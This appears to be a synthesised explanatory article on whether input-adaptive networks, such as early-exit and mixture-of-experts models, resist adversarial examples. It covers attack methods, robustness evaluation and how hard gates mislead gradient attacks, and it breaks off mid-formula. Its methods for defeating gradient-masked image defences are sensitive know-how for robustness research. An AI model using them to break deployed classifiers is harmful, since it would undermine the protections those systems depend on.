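# Input-adaptive and dynamically sparse neural networks as a defence against adversarial examples

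## What an input-adaptive network is and how its robustness is measured

An input-adaptive neural network runs different computations for different inputs. It may stop after ten layers on an easy photograph and run all fifty on a confusing one, or it may pass pictures of animals through one block of weights and pictures of trucks through another. A static network runs the same operations with the same weights on every input. Engineers developed adaptive networks mostly to save computing time, and the survey *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts efficiency first among their advantages.

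Researchers asked later whether the same flexibility helps against adversarial examples, and the answer is less settled. Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has slightly and deliberately altered so that a network gets them wrong. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) say in *Triple Wins* that they were the first to try input-adaptive inference as a defence. Any answer depends heavily on how one measures robustness and which static network one compares against.

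### Adversarial perturbations and the attacker's budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the images and these figures.

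Goodfellow and colleagues computed the noise from the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong a classifier's output is and that training lowers. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. They moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. They explained that this works because the small changes add up. If a unit in the network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the perturbation can shift that sum by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. With ε at about 0.03 of the full brightness range, the shift is as large as the one from flipping about 96 of those values from black to white.

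A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker usually aims to cause any wrong label, within a limit on how much each pixel's value may change (an "ℓ∞ budget"). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, the conventional limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses that limit for its public leaderboard of robust models, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

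The usual attacker is "white-box" and knows everything about the network, including its architecture, its weights and, if it is adaptive, the gate (or router) that picks which part runs. Carlini and colleagues borrow the reasoning for this from cryptography, where experts don't trust a system whose security depends on keeping its design secret. They also concede that real attackers need not respect a per-pixel limit, but they defend the convention on the grounds that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

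### PGD, adversarial training and TRADES

Goodfellow's attack takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around single images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But their networks were static, and abrupt switches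 inside a network can make the gradients misleading, a problem called gradient masking.

The same paper turned the attack into a training method. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with seven PGD steps classified 87.3 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same architecture under ordinary training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 50.0 percent under a seven-step attack and 45.8 percent under a twenty-step one.

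Network size mattered a great deal in these experiments. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Hu and colleagues base their case for adaptive networks partly on this kind of finding. If robustness needs capacity, and more capacity takes more computing time, then a large network that seldom runs in full looks like a good way to get robustness with less computation.

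TRADES, a widely used variant, makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: the share of inputs that the network gets wrong even without an attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. They show how far accuracy and robustness can diverge with a toy example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between two classes over stretches of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack, whereas a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both conditions, which makes it the more robust of the two by the usual measure.

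TRADES therefore trains on a sum of two terms, given here in the form that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises the largest change in the network's predicted probabilities f that a perturbation can cause, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.53 to 50.64 percent, while standard accuracy (accuracy on clean test images) fell from 91.31 to 81.72 percent. Robust accuracy changed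 by 24 points with the same architecture, so a gap of two or three points between an adaptive and a static network is weak evidence that the architectures differ in robustness, unless this weight was tuned equally carefully for both.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the network and counting the images that it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mathematical certificates give a lower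 bound, but it is often far below the true value.

The weaker the attack, the looser the bound, and authors testing their own defence have little incentive to attack it well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that leaves the tester nothing to tune:

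1. Auto-PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size, which starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network is extremely confident. Merely scaling up a network's raw outputs (its logits) can produce that confidence without changing a single decision, and the ratio loss is immune to such scaling.
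3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the most damaging one within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients altogether and tries random changes, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended this per-image rule. If two attacks each break a different half of the test set, accuracy is 50 percent under either attack alone but zero under the per-image rule. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well, with a robust accuracy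 of 44.04 percent. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

It is not always enough for adaptive networks. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop at inference, because such features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. A gate whose output jumps between 0 and 1 comes close to the first exclusion, and a numerical solver inside the network comes close to the last. One model that RobustBench did admit, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4 percent. AutoAttack cut that to 18.50, and when Croce and colleagues simply restarted Square Attack 30 times, 7.40 percent remained. Hence the demand for adaptive attacks, which somebody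 designs against one particular defence after reading how it works. (The word is unfortunate, as an adaptive attack has nothing to do with adaptive networks.)

### The ways a network can adapt

*ERDE* (2025), a paper on training early-exit networks, sorts input-adaptive mechanisms into dynamic depth, dynamic width and dynamic routing. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and grouping the mechanisms by what the gate controls is more useful for studying robustness.

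An *early-exit* network has extra classifiers partway through and stops at the first one that is confident enough. In the networks of Hu and colleagues, a classifier is confident enough when the entropy of its predicted probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below a threshold.

In layer skipping, a small gate before each block of layers outputs 1 to run the block or 0 to skip it and pass its input straight on. Han and colleagues write the rule as $x^{\ell+1} = G(x^\ell)F(x^\ell) + x^\ell$, where F is the block and G is the gate.

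In some networks, a numerical solver determines the depth. The designer defines the network's output as the solution of an equation, and the solver iterates until its error is small enough, which takes longer on some inputs than on others.

A layer can hold several alternative sub-networks, called *experts*, with a router that picks one or a few of them for each input. "Soft" mixtures instead run every expert and blend the outputs using weights that depend on the input, so they save no computation.

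Some input-adaptive networks run every layer but switch off some of the units in each, depending on the input. The units that stay active may be the few with the largest values or those that a small side network selects.

The last two mechanisms are often called "dynamic sparsity", a term that also has a different meaning. In input-dependent sparsity, each input uses its own subset of the weights or activations, and the network must store all the weights because the next input may use others. In dynamic sparse training, the network has few connections from the start, and the training procedure periodically removes weak ones and grows new ones elsewhere. The rewiring stops when training ends, leaving a static sparse network that uses the same connections for every input and has no gate for an attacker to manipulate. Evidence about whether such a network is robust therefore doesn't apply to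 input-adaptive networks.

### What "better than a static network" can mean

A static network uses all its weights on every input, so one number describes its size. An adaptive network needs at least two numbers, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses on a given input. A third measure, the number of arithmetic operations per input (FLOPs), depends on more than the number of active parameters, because a convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the image and some adaptive networks run one block repeatedly. Hu and colleagues average the operations over the whole test set because different images leave the network at different exits.

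A fair baseline could therefore match the adaptive network in total parameters, active parameters or FLOPs. It could also match the network's standard accuracy, which guards against gaining robustness by giving up accuracy, an exchange that TRADES makes easy. Total parameters matter to users with limited memory, and FLOPs to those with limited computing time. Someone testing whether routing itself helps would probably start with active parameters.

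Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, four experts with 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights each, and a router that picks one expert. The router always runs and has 100 × 4 = 400 weights, so the layer stores 40,400 weights and uses 10,400. Unlike these counts, the accuracies below are invented. They are for three classifiers that are identical except for this layer.

| Layer | Total weights | Active weights | Operations (two per active weight) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
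|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, one used | 40,400 | 10,400 | 20,800 | 84% | 48% |
| Small static | 10,400 | 10,400 | 20,800 | 87% | 45% |
| Large static | 40,400 | 40,400 | 80,800 | 86% | 51% |

The expert layer's robust accuracy is three points higher than that of a static network with equal active weights and operations, but three points lower than that of one with equal total weights. If someone retrained the small static network with a heavier TRADES penalty until its standard accuracy also dropped to 84 percent, and its robust accuracy rose to 49 percent, it would be more robust than the expert layer with only a quarter as many weights.

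Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with experts alongside three others for comparison: the full dense network from which they had cut the experts, a small dense network the size of a single path through the experts, and a pruned network that kept the same fraction of weights for every image. On CIFAR-10, with TRADES training and a 50-step PGD attack, the expert network was clearly less robust than the small dense one, despite having many more weights.

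## Why choosing experts per input could lower or raise sensitivity

The expert network of Chen and colleagues had more weights than the small dense network that beat it, which fits poorly with the common view that larger networks are more robust. That view has some mathematical support, based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a classifier's score for some class has a Lipschitz constant of 5, changing the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.5. A small constant therefore limits the damage from any attack, but a large one means only that the score changes sharply near some input.

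### What the number of parameters implies

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Take n training examples with d input values each, and a network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise in them should allow. With high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

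$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this lower bound. Reducing it to about 1 takes roughly nd parameters, d times as many as are needed just to fit n labels.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. If the input distribution satisfies a property called isoperimetry, as Gaussian data do, then in high dimensions the function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Its chance of matching n random labels is therefore small, at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N candidate functions, the chance that at least one matches is at most N times larger. Rounding every parameter of a network to a fine grid barely changes its outputs, so networks with p parameters can be treated as a set of N candidates, with log N about p. A fit becomes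 likely only when p reaches about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

A large network's Lipschitz constant can be far above the lower bound. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites an example by Bombari and colleagues. In their setting, random-feature models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random ones, stay non-robust at every size. Bubeck and Sellke show that a sum of n narrow bumps, one around each training input, comes close to the bound. This function needs n(d+1) parameters, and training may not find one like it.

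The theorem also doesn't closely match the experiments that people use it to explain. It concerns training error and Euclidean distance, whereas attack experiments measure test accuracy under a per-pixel limit, and its bound doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption, and according to Peter, its bound of this type loses the factor d. Bubeck and Sellke tried their formula on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues had seen robust accuracy jump from about 10 to about 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters. With a guessed effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula requires one to ten million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

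The bound depends on the number of stored weights, p, and not on the amount of computation. A mixture of E experts stores about E times the weights of one expert but may run only one of them per input, so its floor is lower by a factor of √E than that of a static network with the same FLOPs. Its floor is no lower than that of a static network with the same total parameters. Early exits add few weights, so they barely change the floor. Bubeck and Sellke give a version for sparse networks in which the number of non-zero weights replaces p, up to logarithms. That version covers static pruned networks, whereas a mixture uses few weights for each input but all of them across inputs. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) similarly conclude that statistical error grows with the parameters of all the experts, even when the router runs only a few per input.

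The rounding step in the proof fails for a router that makes hard choices, because a tiny change in the router's weights can send an input to a different expert and change the output a lot. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that with top-k routing, where only the k highest-scoring experts run, no finite grid is fine enough at small scales. A network whose output jumps also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so any lower bound on that constant is true but uninformative.

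### Sensitivity of the experts and of the router

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, asked whether mixtures can actually collect the √E. To have something differentiable, they analysed soft mixtures, which they call smooth:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{E}p_i(x)f_i(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{e^{\langle s_i,x\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\langle s_j,x\rangle}}$$

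Here f_i is expert i, and s_i is the router's weight vector for it. When x moves, the output changes because the experts' outputs change and because the blend changes. The product rule separates the two effects. Differentiating the softmax gives $\nabla p_i = p_i(s_i-\bar s)$, where $\bar s=\sum_j p_j s_j$ is the average router vector, and Lemma 1 follows:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \sum_i p_i(x)L_{f_i} + \Big\|\sum_i p_i(x)f_i(x)\big(s_i-\bar s(x)\big)\Big\|$$

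The expert term, on the left of the plus sign, is an average of the experts' own Lipschitz constants. The router term is easier to read with two experts, where it simplifies to

$$p_1(1-p_1)\,|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,\|s_1-s_2\|$$

It vanishes when the router is certain, and peaks when the router is split evenly. At p₁ = 1/2 it is a quarter of the gap between the experts times the gap between the router vectors. Suppose both experts have a Lipschitz constant of 2 (all the numbers here are invented):

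| Gap between experts' outputs | Gap between router vectors | Router term at p₁ = 1/2 | Bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Similar experts keep the bound near 2 even with a fairly steep router. Dissimilar experts behind a steep router raise it to 10, five times the constant of either expert. However, the router term falls to only 0.32 for an input that the router assigns to one expert with 99 percent probability, so the bound is large only in a strip around the boundary between experts. This strip gets thinner as the router gets steeper: moving straight across it, p₁ falls from 88 to 12 percent over a distance of 0.5 when the router gap is 8, and over 0.1 when the gap is 40. In the limit of an infinitely steep router, the strip has no width and the output jumps at the boundary.

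So experts should give similar outputs on inputs where the router is close to switching between them. Puigcerver and colleagues suspect that trained experts do, because attacks on V-MoE, their image classifier, changed many routing choices, yet it remained more robust than a dense network. But if the experts agreed on every input, they would be equivalent to one expert stored E times, and the extra parameters would have no benefit.

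### When splitting the data makes the experts smoother

Lemma 1 leaves open how large the experts' own constants are compared with that of a dense network trained on all the data. Puigcerver and colleagues answer this for linear regression with a fixed assignment of training examples to experts. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is simply the length of its weight vector. Let w* be the dense least-squares solution on all inputs X and labels y, and w_i* the solution of expert i on its share, X_i and y_i. Theorem 1 states that

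$$\|w^*\|^2 \ge \sum_{i=1}^{E}\Big(\Big[\|w_i^*\|-\epsilon_1\|X^\top y\|-\epsilon_2\sum_{j\ne i}\|X_j^\top y_j\|\Big]_+\Big)^2$$

where the bracket with a plus sign turns negative values into zero. The number ε₁ measures how badly a set of mutually orthogonal subspaces, one per expert, captures the inputs that each expert receives, and ε₂ measures how much the experts' inputs overlap in direction. If both are zero and all experts have weight vectors of equal length, the dense vector is at least √E times as long as any expert's. With 32 experts that is a factor of 5.7. If the ε's are large, the right-hand side is zero and the theorem is silent.

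An example with two training points shows how choosing experts per input can lower sensitivity. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. The dense solution is the weight vector (1, 1), with length 1.41. Two experts trained on one point each have solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with length 1. If the router picks the expert for the larger coordinate, the mixture computes the maximum of the two coordinates, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, compared with 1.41 for the dense model.

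If the second label is −1 instead, the dense solution becomes (1, −1), still of length 1.41, and the experts' lengths are still 1, so Theorem 1 gives the same gain. But the mixture as a whole cannot have a lower Lipschitz constant than the dense model. The two inputs are 1.41 apart and their labels are 2 apart, so any function that fits both must have a constant of at least 2/1.41 = 1.41, which the dense model already attains. The experts are less steep, but the mixture's output changes more sharply at the boundary between them. Puigcerver and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that mixtures can reach the lower floor of Bubeck and Sellke, but the theorem establishes this only for the experts' constants, without the router term.

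Splitting inputs between experts can also make the experts themselves steeper than a single model. In their counterexample, the second expert gets the first expert's inputs with the signs reversed, but the same labels. In one dimension, suppose the inputs 1 and −1 both have label 1. The best single line through the origin is flat, while the experts have slopes of 1 and −1. The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, because they fit both labels and the flat line fits neither.

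A complementary theorem in the paper's appendix doesn't need orthogonal data, but it requires the experts' tasks to differ enough. It can't show that assigning examples to experts at random lowers sensitivity. If every expert receives the same mix of input directions, the dense weight vector is an average of the experts' vectors, so it is never longer than the longest of them.

### Routers that jump

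These results cover linear experts, a fixed assignment and smooth blending, but deployed mixtures have nonlinear experts, learned routers and top-k selection. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how top-k selection divides the input space into regions, each with its own set of active experts. The output can jump wherever the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores tie. With k = 1, the jump is the full difference between the two experts' outputs. With larger k, it is that difference times the blending weight of the expert that drops out.

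Ties occupy no volume, but the regions around them do. Within a ball of radius R, the share of inputs within ε of a two-way tie shrinks only in proportion to ε/R, and ties among more experts are rarer still. Tran Huu and colleagues also prove that an input drifting at random will almost surely hit a boundary eventually, and that exactly two experts will swap there. An attacker can push the input towards a boundary deliberately. For example, a router might read the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image directly, with weights for its two highest-scoring experts that differ by 0.01 on average. The usual budget of 8/255 then lets the attacker shift the difference in scores by 0.01 × 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, which is enough to reverse a 72 to 28 percent preference.

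As a remedy, Tran Huu and colleagues propose blending in the runner-up experts near a tie so that the output becomes continuous. Another remedy is to limit how fast the router's scores can change. *L2R* (2026) reports results for a router that works on a compressed, low-rank representation. Small Gaussian noise left its top expert unchanged in 67 percent of cases with ordinary dot-product scores and in 98 percent with Lipschitz-controlled scores. However, Gaussian noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.

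### A certified radius that is twice too large

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, go further than Lemma 1 and offer a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. Write F for the mixture's class scores, a_i for the router's weight on expert i, y for the true class and k for a rival. Assume that a perturbation δ changes a_i by at most r_i‖δ‖ and expert i's score for a class by at most L_i‖δ‖, and that these scores never exceed M_i ≤ 1. Theorem 5.4 gives the radius

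$$\epsilon=\min_{k\ne y}\frac{F^{(y)}(x)-F^{(k)}(x)}{\sum_i\big(r_iM_i+a_i(x)L_i\big)}$$

To derive the denominator, mark perturbed values with a prime and split the change in each expert's contribution:

$$a_i'f_i'-a_if_i=(a_i'-a_i)f_i'+a_i(f_i'-f_i)$$

The change in router weight contributes at most r_iM_i‖δ‖, and the change in expert output contributes at most a_iL_i‖δ‖. Summing these bounds over the experts limits how far the true class's score can fall. The proof then compares this fall with the whole margin between the two classes, but its denominator doesn't account for the rival class's score, which can rise at the same time.

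An example with one expert and two classes shows the error. When the input moves by t, the true class scores 0.6 − t and the other class scores 0.4 + t. Both scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the router never changes, so Theorem 5.4 certifies a radius of 0.2. But at t = 0.15, the other class already leads by 0.55 to 0.45. The correct radius is 0.1, where the two scores are equal.

Theorem 5.5 in the same paper does count both classes. It concerns a "dual model" that adds a standard mixture with weight 1 − α to a robust one with weight α, where α is at least one half:

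$$\epsilon=\min_{k\ne y}\frac{\alpha\big(F_R^{(y)}(x)-F_R^{(k)}(x)\big)+\alpha-1}{\alpha\sum_i\big(2r_i+a_i(x)(L_i^{(y)}+L_i^{(k)})\big)}$$

The α − 1 in the numerator accounts for the worst case, in which the standard mixture assigns all its confidence to the rival class. At α = 0.7, the robust mixture needs a margin above 0.43 before the formula certifies anything. At α = 1 only the robust mixture remains, and with M_i = 1 and equal constants for both classes the radius is exactly half that of Theorem 5.4. This halving can change whether an image counts as certified. With a margin of 0.4 and a sum of 7 in the denominator of Theorem 5.4, the claimed radius is 0.057, which is above the budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, but the corrected radius is 0.029, which is below it.

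The corrected bound is still cruder than Lemma 1. If all experts give identical outputs, the router can't affect the result and Lemma 1's router term is zero, but the certificate still counts every r_i, including those of experts that the router hardly uses. The certificate also requires a continuous router, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues used top-1 routing in their experiments. *CertMoE* (2026), a method for language models, handles hard routing such as top-1. It certifies that perturbed inputs will activate only experts from a known pool, certifies the sub-network built from that pool, and takes the smaller of the two radii. The guarantee holds with high probability.

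### Two informal arguments for early exits

None of this theory covers early exits, and Hu and colleagues offer intuitions about them instead of theorems. One is that a network with several exits is a kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Ensembles had already done well as defences, so a multi-exit network should have some of their robustness with less computation. If that is right, a perturbation aimed at one exit should often fail at the others, robustness should drop as the exits share more weights, and an adaptive network could be more robust than the static network it was built from. But ensembles usually average or vote, whereas an early-exit network uses a single exit's answer. An attacker who knows the exit rule needs to fool only the exit that the input will take, or steer the input towards a weaker one.

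Their other argument is that a robust network needs capacity, but only hard inputs need its full depth. If so, attacked images should use more layers than clean ones on average, and forcing every image to exit early should reduce robust accuracy. The argument supports expecting about the same robustness as the full static network for less computation, but not greater robustness. It also depends on the gate identifying hard inputs, and an attacker can try to make an early exit produce a confident but wrong prediction.

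## How hard choices inside a network mislead attacks

To send an image to a weaker exit or expert, an attacker has to know how to change the image so that the gate chooses differently. Standard attacks use the gradient to find such changes, but a gate that makes hard choices provides no gradient for them to follow. An attack on an input-adaptive network can therefore fail even when a damaging perturbation exists well within the perturbation budget.

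### Gates without gradients

Many gates work in two stages. In the notation of *GradMDM* by Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), a small side network first computes a soft value G(x) between 0 and 1, and the gate then compares it with a threshold τ:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1, & G(x)\ge\tau\\ 0, & G(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

The soft value G(x) has a useful gradient, but the hard gate g(x) does not. The gate stays constant until G(x) crosses the threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. For example, a layer-skipping block with a single-number input x outputs g(x)F(x) + x. The product rule gives the slope g(x)F′(x) + g′(x)F(x) + 1. The middle term would capture the effect of the gate opening or closing, but it is zero wherever it is defined, so PGD uses the gradient of only the path that is currently running.

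Top-k routing has the same problem. If the router picks the highest-scoring expert and passes on its output unchanged, the choice has no gradient. Many routers instead multiply the chosen expert's output by a routing weight. This gives the attacker a gradient for that weight, but no information about what the other experts would have output.

A network with a single input x shows how badly a hard choice can mislead an attack. The network is correct whenever its score is positive. When x is at least 0.15, it uses path A, where the score is 1 − x. When x is below 0.15, it uses path B, where the score is x − 0.3. The original input is x = 0.30, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.20, to any value from 0.10 to 0.50.

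| x | Path | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | B | −0.20 | wrong |
| 0.14 | B | −0.16 | wrong |
| 0.16 | A | 0.84 | correct |
| 0.30 (original input) | A | 0.70 | correct |
| 0.50 (where PGD stops) | A | 0.50 | correct |

At x = 0.30 the score falls as x rises, so PGD increases x to 0.50, the edge of the budget. The score there is still positive, so the evaluator counts the defence as successful, although the network misclassifies x = 0.14. More steps or smaller steps wouldn't help, because the score rises to 0.85 as x falls from 0.30 to the gate, and the gradient steers PGD away from the weak path throughout that range.

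Random restarts help here. Path B covers 0.05 of the 0.40 that the attacker can reach, so a uniformly random start has a 12.5 percent chance of landing on it. From there PGD moves down to 0.10 and succeeds. With 20 starts, the chance that at least one lands on path B is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93 percent.

Random restarts are mostly ineffective in high dimensions. Suppose the earlier router, which reads the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image directly, has weights for its two leading experts that differ by exactly 0.01 on every value. The attacker can then shift the difference in scores by up to 0.96. A random start moves about half the values in the wrong direction, so the contributions largely cancel and the standard deviation of the shift is only 0.01, 96 times smaller than the maximum. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker needed three quarters of the budget to reach path B. Here, a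 boundary at three quarters of the maximum shift is 72 standard deviations away, and no feasible number of restarts will reach it. Even a boundary at a twentieth of the maximum shift would take about a million random starts.

### Saturated gates and random gates

Soft gates can also have vanishing gradients. A sigmoid gate with output G has the derivative G(1 − G), which is 0.25 when the gate's raw score is 0 and 0.000045 when it is 10. At a raw score of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds G to exactly 1 and the derivative to exactly 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem in two-class networks trained on voting data. The networks often output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, which made the attack's gradients zero until its designers changed the loss. The equivalent fix for a gate is to attack the raw score instead of the sigmoid's output.

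Some gates add random noise to their scores, so the same image can take different paths on different runs. Each gradient then describes one draw of the noise, and a step that helps on this draw may do harm on the next. The standard remedy is to average the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If L(x; r) is the loss on image x when the noise is r, each step of the attack follows

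$$\frac{\nabla_x L(x;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x L(x;r_n)}{n}$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. The attack reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, although the defence's designers had dismissed attacking over many random choices as computationally impossible.

Hard choices and randomness can occur together, as they did in a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and takes class scores from several of its layers. For each class it then outputs the third-highest of the layers' normalised scores, so the gradient for that class runs mainly through whichever layer happens to be third. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*,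 replaced this choice with a plain average, computed perturbations on the altered copy and then tested them on the original network. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images and the usual budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed on the copy with the average | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over randomness | 27.5% |
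| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

Replacing the hard choice reduced measured robustness more than any other single change. Plain PGD with many steps was also more effective than AutoAttack, which suggests that AutoAttack's standard set of attacks did not handle the noise well.

### RT-ER and the dual model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, whose certificate for mixtures gave a radius twice the correct size, also ran experiments showing how much a hard router can inflate measured robustness. Their network has four experts, each a ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network), and a router that picks one expert per image. They first trained the network only on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it reached a standard accuracy of 92.14 percent. They then attacked the whole network, the experts alone and the router alone.

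| Target of the attack | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 52.54% | 14.25% |
| Experts only | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Router only | 54.67% | 55.20% |

The expert-only attack held the routing weights at their values for the clean image while computing the perturbation. The perturbed image was then run through the complete network, with the routing weights recomputed. These perturbations obey the same budget as the others, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 2.95 percent. PGD on the whole network overstated it by about 50 percentage points.

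Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are more vulnerable than routers. The table also supports the conclusion that an attack on the whole network can miss half the vulnerable images. A plausible reason is that the router kept switching experts between PGD steps, so each step partly undid the one before.

They blame router switching for another problem too. When they applied ordinary adversarial training to this mixture, its standard accuracy suddenly fell by more than 20 points between epochs 80 and 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and its accuracy under PGD fell by more than 10. In their explanation, ordinary adversarial training looks after the output of the whole mixture and can leave single experts weak, and a perturbation that flips the router may send the image to one of those. Their method, robust training with experts' robustification (RT-ER), adds a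 penalty for the runner-up expert:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_2(x)\big)$$

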